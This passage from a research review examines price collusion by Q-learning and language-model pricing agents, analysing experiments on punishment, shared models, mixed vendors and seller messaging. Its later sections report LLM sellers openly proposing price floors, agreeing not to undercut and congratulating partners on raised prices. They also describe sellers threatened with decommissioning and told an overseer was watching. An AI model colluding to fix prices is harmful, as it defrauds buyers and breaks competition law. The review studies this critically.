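High prices can also result when algorithms fail to find a profitable price cut. Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, studied simple learning algorithms that buy and sell stored electricity. The algorithms quickly reached decisions that looked collusive, which Abada and Lambin attribute to imperfect exploration rather than sophisticated strategy. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* cites a similar result for price-setting Q-learners, whose collusion disappears when they experiment enough.

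Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, accept that some high prices are "spurious" in this sense, since they can arise even in markets designed to make collusion impossible. They classify the prices in their 2020 experiment as genuine collusion because of how the algorithms responded to forced price cuts and because of the effect of the discount factor.

To study the learning process, den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, reduced the market to two prices, the competitive price and the monopoly price. With one period of memory, each seller then has 16 possible strategies and a pair has 256 combinations, few enough to check one by one. (With 15 prices, the number of combinations has 530 digits.) Three strategies form an equilibrium when both sellers use them. The first is always charging the low price, and the second is the familiar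 one of punishing a price cut forever. The third, "win-stay, lose-shift", charges the high price if both sellers charged the same price last period and the low price otherwise. After a cut, both sellers charge the low price for one period and then return to the high one.

Win-stay, lose-shift is an equilibrium only once less than about 29% of a seller's choices are random, which partly explains why learning takes so long. Even then, both sellers have to choose the high price by chance at about the same time, more than once. In 1,000 simulations, 41% of pairs ended up with win-stay, lose-shift, 2% with permanent punishment and 4% with permanent competition. The other 53% settled on combinations of strategies that were not equilibria. The researchers also show that strategies with no collusive purpose can produce the same fall and recovery in prices after a forced price cut.

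The final version of *Artificial Collusion*, published in *Management Science* in 2026, argues that Q-learners reach collusion only on timescales irrelevant to the firm's own objective. The arithmetic supports this. At a discount factor of 0.95, the first 100 periods account for 99.4% of the value of all future profit. Real firms discount the next day's profit less than that, but setting 400,000 prices would take more than a thousand years at one a day, or about 46 years at one an hour.

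Firms could train their sellers in a simulation first, as Calvano and colleagues suggest, but the sellers would then face a rival they had not trained with. When Calvano and colleagues paired sellers from different sessions, the profit index fell from 0.85 to about 0.20. It recovered in less than a tenth of the original training time, but that would still require tens of thousands of periods of charging real prices in the market.

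*Artificial Collusion* also objects that the experiment commits both firms to use the same algorithm with the same settings and to start at the same time, although the first alternative rule the researchers tried earned more. The researchers think firms would need an explicit cartel agreement to coordinate these choices. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* adds that there is no evidence that Q-learning is widely used in pricing.

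### Learning from prices not tried

A standard Q-learner updates only its value estimate for the price it charged. *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2022) points out that even a simple shopkeeper does better, using sales at one price to infer something about what would have happened at another.

Suppose two sellers offer identical goods that cost 2 to make, and one charges 7 while the other charges 8. The seller charging 8 sells nothing. If it is a standard Q-learner, it lowers its estimate of what charging 8 will earn but learns nothing about 6.90, which would have won every customer. A seller that also calculates what its other prices would have earned raises its estimate for 6.90 immediately.

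Asker and colleagues compared the two methods in a market where buyers pay up to 10 and sellers put no weight on future profit. Sellers that evaluated every price soon reached the competitive level, just above 2. The standard learners settled well above it, even though punishment cannot deter sellers that ignore future profit. Building in only the fact that demand falls as price rises lowered prices far more effectively than extra experimentation did.

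When the sellers valued future profit and remembered past prices, even those that evaluated every price charged more than the competitive level, though significantly less than the standard learners. The threat of lower future profit explains part of that increase, but Asker and colleagues found that much of the gap remained when sellers could not respond to past prices.

Their explanation does not carry over easily to language models. GPT-4 evidently knew that undercutting sells more, and it priced high anyway.

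### What the punishment pattern is evidence of

In 2026, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso replicated the original result and then tested whether it shows punishment. They trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learners for two million periods each, then switched off learning and experimentation. The average price index was 0.668. When they forced one seller to cut its price for one period, its rival lowered its price in 1,013 pairs, and both sellers returned to their old prices or price cycle in 1,006 pairs (98.2% of the 1,024). The cut lost money in 92% of pairs. These results agree with the 2020 experiment.

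They then forced a seller to *raise* its price to the monopoly level. In 960 pairs the rival responded by lowering its own price, on average from 1.78 to about 1.51, much as it did when the seller cut its price. Repeated-game theory allows a strategy that punishes any departure, even a price increase, but such a response is clearly not aimed at cheating.

The return to the old prices is also less informative than it looks. With learning off, the last two prices determine the next two, so the market follows a fixed path from each of the 225 states. For each of 914 pairs, every path ended at the same prices or the same cycle, so the pair would have returned after any disturbance. Even tables filled with random numbers returned 70% of the time, although they took about 14 periods instead of five.

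Calvano and colleagues had argued that a mechanical return could not explain why both sellers sometimes cut their prices *further* after a small forced cut. This argument seems weak here because a table of 225 separate entries can send prices anywhere on the way back. It would be a good argument if prices had to return smoothly.

In the most damaging test, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated the most profitable sequence of prices a seller could set against its rival, which was possible because the rival's table no longer changed. In 1,023 of the 1,024 pairs, at least one seller could have earned more by deviating, and the average gain over all sellers was 17.5% of discounted profit. Calvano and colleagues had found in 2020 that about half their pairs were already playing best replies to each other, with an average loss of only 0.2%. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso attribute the difference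 to the kind of deviation tested, since the 2020 study considered a single price change and theirs considered a complete plan. Training also differed, and when they trained five pairs to the 2020 stopping rule, the average gain fell to 10.4%.

The fall and recovery of prices after a forced cut is good evidence that a seller loses by cutting once and then resuming its old strategy, but poor evidence that a high price is safe from a rival that plans several periods ahead. The sellers don't find the profitable plans because they stop experimenting when they have hardly visited most of the table. If high prices depend on this, a longer price list should lower them, since the same amount of experimentation has to cover more cells. With the training time fixed, the price index did fall, from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.23 with 200.

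Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that sellers never try deviating, but "not because it would not pay". That conclusion is reasonable for the planned deviations, but it does not explain the 2020 control experiments, in which sellers without memory, or with little interest in the future, did not keep prices high. The sellers' reactions to each other must therefore have mattered in 2020. The new study used only one discount factor and always gave sellers a memory. Both sets of results fit a pair of sellers that has learned a shared habit, which makes the simplest form of cheating unprofitable, though other forms could still be profitable.

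The same caution applies to tests of language models. On Tran and Yu's one-period test, Q-learners count as punishers, with a response of 1.30 for each unit of a price cut. GPT-5.2 does match price cuts, but no one has calculated the best strategy against it.

### High prices without threats

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) proves that high prices can arise without threats or mistakes, the two explanations considered in the debate so far. In the paper's model, one seller commits to a "no-regret" algorithm, which in the long run earns at least as much as any single fixed price would have earned against the same rival prices. The second seller then looks for a profitable policy against it. If the second seller earns at least as much as it would by pricing at random, both sellers earn a substantial share of the monopoly revenue.

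For example, two sellers offer identical goods that cost nothing to make, and one buyer pays up to 1.00 and takes the cheaper offer. One seller learns by trial and error. The other ignores its rival and tosses a coin each period, charging 1.00 on heads and 0.48 on tails. The learning seller can charge 0.47 and always make the sale, or charge 0.99 and make it half the time, for an average of 0.495, so it learns to charge 0.99. The other seller makes the sale at 0.48 in the remaining periods, earning 0.24 on average. The buyer pays about 0.74 on average, whereas competition would drive the price close to zero.

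The second seller's prices do not depend on anything its rival does, so they cannot be a threat. They are not an obvious mistake either, because if the seller switched to a steady 0.98, the learner would eventually undercut that price too and leave it with nothing. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues also prove that, when the learner uses a stricter no-regret method, some fixed random mixture of prices gives neither seller a reason to change its algorithm. They prove only that prices reach a small fraction of the monopoly price, but their numerical results suggest at least 74%.

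Hartline calls this kind of market non-competitive but not collusive. The result depends on the two sellers behaving differently. When both use common no-regret methods in the market with identical goods, prices converge to the competitive level.

*Learning to Charge More* gives a related result for Q-learners, with a lower limit on the probability that high prices emerge. Once the sellers stop experimenting, they stay at the prices they have reached.

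### The two kinds of agent compared

| | Q-learning sellers | Language-model agents |
|---|---|---|
| Periods needed to settle | 400,000 to several million | Often fewer than 300 |
| Knowledge at the start | A list of possible prices | General knowledge of demand, rivals and price wars |
| Main influences on the price | Experimentation, learning method, length of the price list | Instructions, market data, choice of model, size of the numbers |
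| Meeting an unfamiliar rival | Coordination mostly collapses | High prices can emerge without joint training |
| Profit from undercutting them | A single cut usually loses, but a planned deviation gains 17.5% on average | Large against models that ignore cuts, but GPT-5.2 matches a single cut |
| What an investigator can read | The complete strategy, with no recognisable pattern | Plans in plain language, which the agent may not follow |

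The two strongest practical objections to the Q-learning results are that the agents take too long to learn and that firms would have to train them together. Both objections are much weaker for language models. Two firms can buy access to the same model independently and start on different days, and the model already comes with knowledge of pricing. A pair of GPT-4 agents reached high prices within 300 periods, less than a thousandth of the time that Q-learners needed.

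However, rewording a language model's instructions can change its prices, a weakness that Q-learners don't share because they receive no text. One sentence in the prompt stopped GPT-5.2 from matching price cuts in full.

It is less clear which kind of agent is easier to exploit. *Collusion by mistake*, by Lambin, Abada and Tchakarov, found in simulations that some more sophisticated algorithms take advantage of Q-learners that seem to collude, and suggests that better algorithms may sometimes solve the problem. GPT-5.2 is a reason to doubt this, because it defended its price, while rivals could freely undercut the less capable small open models.

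### Language models trained by trial and error

Reinforcement learning, the family of methods that includes Q-learning, can also train a language model. Tran and Yu did this with Qwen3-0.6B, a very small open model, in the logit market. The model played in groups of eight sessions. The training program scored each price by adding the profit from that period to the discounted profit from later periods, then made prices that scored above the group's average more likely. Later profits reflect the rival's reactions, so the model could learn about punishment. Before training, it charged about 7.40, far above the monopoly price, and did not respond to its rival.

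What it learned depended on the rival it trained against:

- **A copy of itself.** Prices fell to about the competitive level within 50 rounds of training, but the model had only learned to add half a unit to its cost. It ignored a 10% price cut. When Tran and Yu multiplied all amounts by ten, it still added half a unit, charging about 10.50 where the competitive price was 14.73.
- **Tit-for-tat, a program that copies the other seller's last price.** The model learned to stay at the monopoly level, since the program answered every cut with the same cut. A version trained to value only current profit undercut to the competitive price. When Tran and Yu paired the patient model with itself, both copies charged 2.00, twice their cost, but neither responded to a cut. A 10% cut therefore paid.
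- **A cheater, a program that undercut the monopoly price by 10–25% in about half of all periods.** The model learned to match the cheater's last price. Two copies of it also charged 2.00, but each followed a 10% cut in full and mostly kept its price down for at least eight periods, so the cut lost money.

The last two pairs had nearly the same prices and profits, and only forcing a price cut could distinguish them. Training against the cheater also produced enforcement that nobody had asked for. The model learned to match price cuts because matching was profitable against a rival that undercut, and the same rule protected a high price when the model faced a copy of itself. A firm might get the same result by training an agent on its experience with an aggressive discounter.

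This happened in only four of nine training runs with different random seeds, and only narrowly in two of those four. With so few runs, the true share could be anywhere from 14% to 79%. In two other runs, the copies undercut each other into a price war. Even successful enforcement was weak, because the copies charged slightly more than the monopoly price, which made price cuts of up to 5% profitable even when the rival matched them.

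Responding with a low enough price, well below the competitive level, would have made the cheater stop undercutting for ten periods. This would have been more profitable than matching the cheater's price, but no language model learned to do it without help. In about 40,000 responses to cheating, each training run tried such a price only 5 to 23 times, too rarely for the training to reinforce it. Q-learners, which try every price, learned to respond this way in 49 of 50 runs when given 30 times as much experience as the language model, but in only one of 50 when given the same amount.

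## Do prices stay high when sellers differ or multiply?

Most of these experiments use the same agent for every firm. Real competitors may buy their models from different companies, give their agents different goals and data, or face several rivals instead of one. Whether such differences would lower prices depends partly on whether prices were high because the agents were identical.

### Two sellers that share a model

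Cao and Hu (2026) offer a theory in *LLM Collusion* in which sharing a model matters a great deal. In each round, two sellers ask the same language model whether to charge a high or a low price, and both follow its advice. If both charge the high price, each earns $2r$, where $r$ is between 1 and 2. If both charge the low price, each earns 2. If their prices differ, the seller with the high price earns $r$ and the other earns $2+r$. Whatever its rival does, a seller earns $2-r$ more by charging the low price.

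Two numbers describe the model. Its propensity $\theta$ is the share of rounds in which it leans towards the high price. Its output fidelity $\rho$, between 0.5 and 1, is the probability that the advice to each seller matches that lean. Both sellers get advice based on the same lean, so their prices tend to agree. From time to time the provider retrains the model on the sellers' results, and $\theta$ rises if sellers earned more on average from high prices than from low ones.

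Suppose $r=1.5$, $\theta=0.5$ and $\rho=0.9$. A seller told to charge the high price has a high-priced rival 82% of the time and earns 2.73 on average. A seller told to charge the low price has a high-priced rival 18% of the time and earns 2.27. Retraining therefore raises $\theta$, even though any seller charging the high price could have earned 0.5 more by charging the low price instead. This happens because retraining attributes profit to a seller's own high price when it came from the rival's high price.

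High prices can last only if the fidelity is above

$$\rho_c=\frac{1+\sqrt{(2-r)/r}}{2}$$

which is 0.79 in this example. Below that level, $\theta$ falls to zero from any starting point. Above it, the starting point matters: with a fidelity of 0.9, a model that starts with $\theta$ above 0.08 ends at 0.92, and one that starts lower ends at zero. Firms have ordinary reasons to want high fidelity, since it makes prices consistent and easier to explain. Rare retraining also makes the result depend more on the initial bias, because larger batches of data leave less to chance.

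Sellers don't punish each other in this theory, so it describes autonomous algorithmic collusion rather than tacit collusion as Harrington defines it. The theory also assumes that the provider learns from competing sellers' profits, an assumption Cao and Hu defend by pointing to default data-sharing settings. The shared lean is harder to justify, because two separate calls to a model draw their randomness independently. A lean that changes from round to round but is common to both sellers would have to come from something in both prompts, such as the price history.

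The January version argues that sellers might share habits even if they use different providers, because the providers train on similar texts and copy each other's models. The abstract of Cao and Hu's June revision, *Supracompetitive Pricing Under AI Monoculture*, says that using more providers pushes the market towards competition. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (Jo, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) reaches a related theoretical result, that buyers do worse as firms' algorithms become more correlated.

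### Differences in patience, data and algorithm

Keppo and colleagues tested several differences between two sellers, using agents built on the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model. They ran each pairing ten times, for up to 1,000 periods per run. A run stopped early if the two prices stayed within 5% of each other for 100 periods in a row.

| Pair of sellers | Price | Above the competitive price |
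|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 1.80 | 22% |
| Patient agent and short-sighted agent | 1.62 | 10% |
| Agent that sees its rival's prices and agent that doesn't | 1.58 | 7% |
| Language model and Q-learner that keeps learning | 1.58* | 8% |
| Language model and Q-learner that has stopped learning | 1.51* | 2% |
| 32-billion and 14-billion-parameter models | 1.78 | 21% |

(*These runs never met the stopping rule, and the figure is the lower of the two prices in period 1,000. The others are average prices.)

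Keppo and colleagues conclude that collusion between these agents is fragile, but their figures show no extra effect from pairing agents that differ in patience. Two short-sighted agents charged 1.47 and two patient ones charged 1.80. The mixed pair charged close to the midpoint, 1.64, as one would expect if each agent simply brought its own tendency to the market. With GPT-5-mini, however, the mixed pair charged 2.00, well above the midpoint of 1.68 and slightly above the monopoly price.

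The result for data has no such comparison, because Keppo and colleagues did not run a pair in which neither seller saw the other's prices. They explain the lower price with a model in which a seller detects a price cut only with probability $d$. The critical discount factor then becomes

$$\delta^*=\frac{\pi^D-\pi^M}{(\pi^D-\pi^M)+d\,(\pi^M-\pi^N)}$$

Worse detection raises the threshold, as they say, but not by enough to explain the result. Given the profits in the logit market, an agent with their discount factor of 0.95 would still have reason to hold the monopoly price even if its rival noticed only one price cut in 25. A seller that can't see its rival's price can also infer a cut from a drop in its own sales.

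In their example run, the agent that wasn't shown its rival's prices stayed at 1.60. The other settled at 1.55, close to the 1.53 that would earn it the most against a fixed price of 1.60. This suggests a simpler explanation: one seller kept its price out of habit and the other competed against it, as in Hartline's example.

To explain the result with Q-learners, Keppo and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of algorithm could not interpret each other's signals. But a Q-learner also does badly against an unfamiliar Q-learner, which *Sticky Collusion* (2026) attributes to strategies fitted to a training partner. The training may also have been inadequate. The settings reported by Keppo and colleagues imply that each Q-learner made about 250 random choices during training, compared with about 250,000 in the experiment by Calvano and colleagues. Without a test of two such Q-learners in the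 same market, there is no way to know whether they would have set high prices even with each other.

Prices have both risen and fallen in other pairings of a language model with a simpler program. Bichler and colleagues put their agent with the full price record into the market for identical goods, where cost is 0.10 and buyers pay up to 0.36. One rival raised its price a step after a sale and lowered it after a period without one. The agent matched that rival's price from period 3, both made sales at every step, and by period 21 both charged the 0.36 maximum. Another rival was a learning program that calculated what every possible price would have earned. It undercut the agent and took most of the profit. After about 200 periods the agent gave up its high price, and both prices fell to about 0.19. Each result comes from a single run, but they show that a rival using a different algorithm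 can raise an agent's price as well as lower it.

### More sellers

Keppo and colleagues also ran markets with three, four and five patient agents. They report prices 36%, 11% and 3% above the competitive level, compared with 22% for two sellers. These percentages all use the competitive price for two sellers, 1.47. But in the logit market, each added seller lowers the competitive price and raises the monopoly price, because buyers have more products to choose from. The table shows the results recalculated with the demand formula for each number of sellers.

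| Sellers | Price | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Above the competitive price | Price index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 22% | 0.73 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 46% | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 23% | 0.42 |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 15% | 0.26 |

The four sellers charged about as much above the competitive price for their market as the two sellers did. Keppo and colleagues describe the five sellers as failing to collude, but even the cheapest of them charged 15% more than the competitive price for five sellers. Buyers paid less with four or five sellers than with two, but they would have paid even less at competitive prices.

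The convergence test was also harder to pass with five sellers, because ten pairs of prices had to stay within 5%, rather than one pair. A market where four agents hold the same high price and one stays 6% below it would count as a failure to collude.

Keppo and colleagues do not explain why three sellers charged more than two. The monopoly price rose from 1.92 to 2.00, which accounts for part of the increase, but the agents also went from three quarters of the way to the monopoly price to all of it. They may have found the monopoly price exactly, or they may have chosen 2.00 because it is a round number and twice the unit cost. One agent justified it by saying it "aligns with competitors' pricing strategies". The standard deviation across the ten runs was only 0.018, so nearly every market must have ended very close to 2.00. Multiplying all amounts by 3.2 would help to tell the explanations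 apart, because the monopoly price would then be 6.40, which is not a round number.

The theory of punishment does not predict the later fall in prices either. In this market, the critical discount factor for the monopoly price rises from 0.39 with two sellers to 0.49, 0.56 and 0.62 with three, four and five, all far below the agents' discount factor of 0.95. If extra sellers make high prices harder to sustain, the more likely reason is that more agents have to arrive at the same price without talking. This fits the agents' notes, which show that they worried more about undercutting as the number of sellers grew.

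### Models from different companies

Lee varied which companies' models ran the sellers and kept the number of sellers at four. Lee used each company's cheapest model, with reasoning at its lowest setting: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek's flash model. Lee tested 11 combinations: four markets with a single model, six with two sellers on each of two models, and one with all four models. Each combination had 20 runs of 200 periods, and the results come from the last 50 periods of each run.

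| Model used by all four sellers | Profit index | Average price | Opening price | Runs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 2.50 | 19 |
| Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 3.00 | 19 |
| DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 2.74 on average | 14 |
| GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 1.87 on average | 0 |

(The competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price 2.05. Opening prices include the mixed markets.)

Sellers in the GPT markets earned none of the monopoly gain, but they did not compete either. In 14 of 20 runs, prices drifted to between 2.8 and 3.2, so high that many buyers bought nothing. In two other runs, prices fell below cost. The agents' plans contained no profit calculation, only rules for staying near their rivals' prices, so prices followed whichever seller had moved last. Prices in four Gemini markets also stayed at the opening level of 3.00, which the agents described as a stable cooperative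 equilibrium, although each seller earned less than half the competitive profit.

Every Gemini seller in the experiment opened at exactly 3.00, and every Claude seller at exactly 2.50, although the models could vary their answers. Cao and Hu have this kind of shared tendency in mind. Prices then fell for about 30 periods and mostly stopped moving, so a market that started higher tended to stay higher.

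Lee compared profits in each mixed market with the average profits in the single-model markets for the same models. The price comparison in this report applies the same method to Lee's average prices.

| Mixed market | Profit index | Average of the models alone | Price | Average of the models alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 0.76 | 2.08 | 2.10 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 0.48 | 1.82 | 1.90 |
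| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 0.52 | 1.56 | 1.71 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.35 | 0.29 | 2.06 | 2.46 |
| Claude and GPT | −0.04 | 0.32 | 1.55 | 2.27 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | −0.11 | 0.04 | 1.55 | 2.07 |
| All four | 0.02 | 0.40 | 1.41 | 2.08 |

The profit index averaged 0.31 across the mixed markets and 0.40 across the single-model ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Lee concludes that mixing models does not by itself reduce collusion, and that the result depends on which models are present. The two-model mixtures with Gemini earned more than the average of what their models earned in single-model markets, while the other two-model mixtures and the all-four market earned less. On Lee's main test, no mixture's effect is statistically significant after correction for seven comparisons, although the all-four market's effect narrowly is on another test. The effect of mixing Gemini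 and GPT changed direction between the two batches of runs.

Mixing models benefited buyers more clearly in prices than in profits. In all seven mixtures, prices were lower than the average for the same models alone. Mixing often replaced overpricing with prices closer to the competitive level, and the profit index is low in both cases. Most of the improvement came from markets with GPT, whose prices rose less when its rivals were other models. Without GPT, mixing lowered the average price by only 0.02 to 0.15, and Gemini with Claude still priced slightly above the monopoly level.

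The market with all four models came closest to competition, with an average price of 1.41. Buyers got 94% of what they would gain if prices fell from the monopoly level to the competitive level. Lee argues that a single Gemini seller could not keep the price up against three rivals that started lower on average. But this market also included GPT, and only 11 of 100 runs with GPT settled, compared with 102 of 120 without it. Lee did not test Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek together without GPT, so the low price could come from the variety of models or from one erratic seller.

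Lee disagrees with Keppo and colleagues less than their conclusions suggest. Keppo and colleagues mostly added a seller with a reason or a tendency to charge less, and prices fell. When they changed only the size of the model, the price hardly moved, although the agents took 458 periods to converge instead of 195. Lee changed the vendor, and two models that both priced high alone also priced high together. Lee also cites a study by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, in which pairs from different vendors colluded about as much as pairs from the same vendor. Using models from different vendors therefore does little to prevent collusion if the models behave similarly.

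### The cheaper seller usually earns more

In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini kept prices high but gained less from them than DeepSeek and Claude, the other two models that earned a share of the monopoly gain. With two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, the Gemini sellers charged 1.85 on average and had a profit index of 0.59, while the DeepSeek sellers charged 1.79 and had an index of 0.87. Across the two-model markets, DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. In the market with all four models, Claude earned slightly more than DeepSeek.

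A seller that is slightly cheaper than its rivals wins more customers, but the rivals usually let it continue. After period 30, a Gemini seller that a rival had newly undercut lowered its price in the next period only 22% of the time, and a Claude seller only 18%. Economists call this arrangement price leadership, in which one firm keeps its price high and its rivals profit by staying just below it.

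The same pattern appeared when Fish and colleagues paired the profit text with the undercutting text. A profit gap as large as theirs would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 repetitions. Keppo and colleagues' example run with two model sizes also showed the pattern. They call the larger model the leader, but it ended up charging less than the smaller one, about 1.75 against 1.80. At those prices, the larger model earns 34.3 per period, more than its share of the monopoly profit, and the smaller model earns 30.0.

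This does not mean that a firm gains by choosing the more competitive agent, because that choice also changes what its rival charges. Keppo and colleagues' prices for patient and short-sighted agents make it possible to estimate the trade-off. In the example run for the mixed pair, the patient agent charged 1.65 and the short-sighted one 1.60. The demand formula then gives these profits per period:

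| The firm's own agent | Rival's agent is patient | Rival's agent is short-sighted |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | 32.7 | 26.4 |
| Short-sighted | 29.8 | 22.3 |

The short-sighted agent earns more than its patient rival in the mixed market, but its owner would earn even more with a patient agent, whichever kind the rival uses. Keppo and colleagues leave open whether firms would deliberately make their pricing systems alike. By these estimates, two firms that each tried both kinds of agent and kept the more profitable one would both end up with patient agents, without coordinating.

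## What changes when the agents can send each other messages?

Sellers that see only each other's prices have to find a common high price by trial and error, and a seller that cuts its price can't explain why. Messages could help with both problems. A seller can propose a price, and after a cut it can write that it was only testing demand, so its rivals may return to the high price instead of starting a price war. It can also state a threat that rivals would otherwise have to infer from past prices.

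A seller that undercuts its rivals gains just as much whatever it has promised them. Messages should therefore matter mainly by helping patient sellers agree on one of the many prices they could sustain. Reassurance can even undermine collusion, because if rivals accept every excuse, the threat of punishment no longer deters a seller from cheating repeatedly.

Messages also let agents collude explicitly. When one seller proposes a minimum price and another agrees, they are doing what the members of an ordinary cartel do. A court may or may not treat messages between programs as an agreement between their owners, but an investigator would at least have the messages as evidence.

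### Higher asking prices, fewer sales

*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) compared sellers with and without a message channel. In a double auction, buyers post bids, sellers post asking prices (asks), and a trade takes place when a bid reaches an ask. The market had five buyers and five sellers and ran for 30 rounds. Language models ran both the buyers and the sellers, whereas most of these experiments use a formula for the buyers.

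In each round, each agent could trade one lot of an unnamed metal, worth 80 to every seller and 100 to every buyer. The program matched the highest bids with the lowest asks and set the price halfway between the two. The researchers drew the first bids at random between 80 and 85 and the first asks between 95 and 100, to keep these offers from steering a whole session. Every agent kept a memory and a page of strategy notes. When the message channel was open, each seller could send one message per round to all the other sellers, and the prompt did not suggest a use for the channel.

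In the first comparison, all agents ran on GPT-4.1, with ten sessions with messages and ten without. With messages, sellers asked higher prices, and their asks grew more alike over the session. GPT-4.1-mini, which scored the sellers' private reasoning without seeing the messages, also gave higher scores for intent to coordinate. Without messages, asks were above the competitive level only in the first ten rounds.

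Yet the sellers who could message each other earned less. The table's last column is total profit divided by average profit per trade, which roughly equals the number of trades made, out of a possible 150.

| Sellers | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit | Trades implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, no messages | 87.71 | 613 | 79 |
| GPT-4.1, messages | 90.52 | 451 | 43 |
| GPT-4.1, messages, pressure from management | 96.26 | 378 | 23 |
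| GPT-4.1, messages, buyers on both models | 91.44 | 603 | 53 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, messages, buyers on both models | 88.63 | 536 | 62 |
| Three GPT-4.1 and two Claude, messages, buyers on both models | 89.37 | 638 | 68 |

The sellers who could talk got almost 3 more per lot but sold only slightly more than half as many lots. By the same arithmetic, buyers also did worse, gaining about 980 in total when sellers could not talk and about 410 when they could. Most of that difference came from lost trades rather than higher prices. Agrawal and colleagues note that the talking sellers turned more of their high asks into profit near the end, so they might have done better in a longer session.

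With only ten sessions, these gaps could easily be due to chance. Based on the published margins of error, a price gap this large would appear about 6% of the time if messages made no difference, and a profit gap this large about 25% of the time. Which model the buyers run on seems to matter as much as whether the agents can send messages. GPT-4.1 sellers with messages earned about 150 more when some of the buyers ran on Claude.

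The benchmark also has a problem. The researchers take 90, the midpoint between the two valuations, as the competitive price. But supply equals demand at any price between 80 and 100, because five sellers want to sell and five buyers want to buy. A trade price of 96 shows that sellers gained more from the trade than buyers did, which could happen without a cartel. The growing similarity of the asks is better evidence of coordination than the price level.

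Claude sellers were more likely than GPT-4.1 sellers to lower an ask to secure a trade. They coordinated less and earned somewhat less. The mixed group earned the most of the three, with prices just below 90, but the margins of error for all three groups overlap.

To apply pressure from management, a message from the chief executive warned sellers that the firm was tracking the average price of their closed trades and would decommission them if they did not keep "healthy profit margins". Coordination scores were high from the first round and the trade price rose above 96, while total profit fell. Agrawal and colleagues describe this as sellers colluding sooner and at a higher level. That may be right, but the message gave sellers an incentive to raise the price per trade, not total profit, and even a seller acting alone would have had reason to hold out for more. A warning that an overseer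 was reading the messages lowered the average trade price to about 86, but made almost no difference when sellers were also under pressure from management.

### How often do agents propose a cartel?

*An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, a post also titled "Emergent Price-Fixing by LLM Auction Agents", describes a test of thirteen models. Three buyers and three sellers traded for eight rounds in a sealed-bid market, where no agent could see the others' current offers. As in the metal auction, the price was the midpoint of the matched bid and ask. Agents could send private messages to any buyer or seller. Their only goal was to maximise cumulative profit.

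Afterwards, OpenAI's o3 read the record of each game and gave an "illegality score" out of 10 for anti-competitive conduct. The table shows how often each model scored 7 or more.

| Developer | Share of games, by model |
|---|---|
| xAI | Grok 4: 75%; Grok 3 Mini: 30%; Grok 3: 19% |
| DeepSeek | R1: 71%; V3: 26% |
| OpenAI | o4-mini: 62%; o3: 51%; GPT-4o: 23% |
| Alibaba | Qwen-3 235B: 57% |
| Mistral | Medium 3: 47% |
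| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 39% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4: 36%; Claude Sonnet 4: 32% |

(Grok 3 Mini ran with high reasoning effort. Grok 3 and both Claude models ran without reasoning.)

In many of the messages, sellers colluded openly by proposing minimum asks, telling each other not to undercut, and arranging to take turns being the cheapest. A Claude Sonnet 4 seller congratulated its partners on having "pushed clearing prices from 66 to 83". Models that reason at length before answering tended to score higher, as DeepSeek R1 did compared with V3, though Grok 3 Mini is an exception.

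The percentages are less reliable than the messages, because the only judge was o3, one of the models under test, and some of its verdicts are odd. In one set of games, sellers could not write to other sellers, so they wrote to buyers. A Claude Opus 4 seller agreed with a buyer that it would ask 40 and the buyer would bid 64, for a price of 52, and o3 gave this 9 out of 10. Such a deal might break an exchange's rules, but a buyer and a seller who agree on a price are not a cartel. Several of the high scores in the main games also rest partly on such deals.

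The instructions may also have raised the scores. They told each agent that it was purely an execution algorithm and that another system handled risk checks, which an agent could take to mean that legality was not its responsibility. The score measures what agents wrote, so a seller's proposal for a price floor can raise it even if nobody keeps to that floor.

### Talk of collusion at falling prices

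The gap between what agents say and the prices they set is clearest in *Smart Agent-Based Modelling with LLMs* (Neves and Bussmann, 2026), by two researchers at CADE, Brazil's competition authority. The paper reuses the market of Han and colleagues, where the competitive price is 6 and the monopoly price is 8. Its agents ran on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash or on Sabiá-3, which the Brazilian company Maritaca AI trained for Portuguese. Gemini received the same prompt in English and in Portuguese.

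The fairest test of the effect of messages compares agents told to "actively explore" prices, since these agents were run both with and without a conversation before each round. The prices below are calculated from the published sales figures, because average sales determine the average price exactly in this market.

| Pair of agents | Price, no messages | Price, messages | Profit per seller, no messages | Profit per seller, messages |
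|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, English | 7.00 | 6.19 | 3,371 | 3,085 |
| Gemini, Portuguese | 7.98 | 5.36 | 3,557 | 2,729 |
| Sabiá-3, Portuguese | 7.90 | 6.55 | 3,311 | 3,099 |
| Competitive benchmark | 6.00 | 6.00 | 3,200 | 3,200 |

Prices fell in all three cases, and every pair that could talk earned less than it would have by competing. Neves and Bussmann nevertheless write that supra-competitive prices emerged in every scenario, and that Gemini in Portuguese "excels in prices and profits" when agents can communicate. Their own tables contradict this. With messages, the Gemini sellers in Portuguese had median prices of 4.95 and 5.44. These low prices are not a misprint, because the demand formula gives sales of 954 and 807 at those prices, close to the reported medians of 951 and 805.

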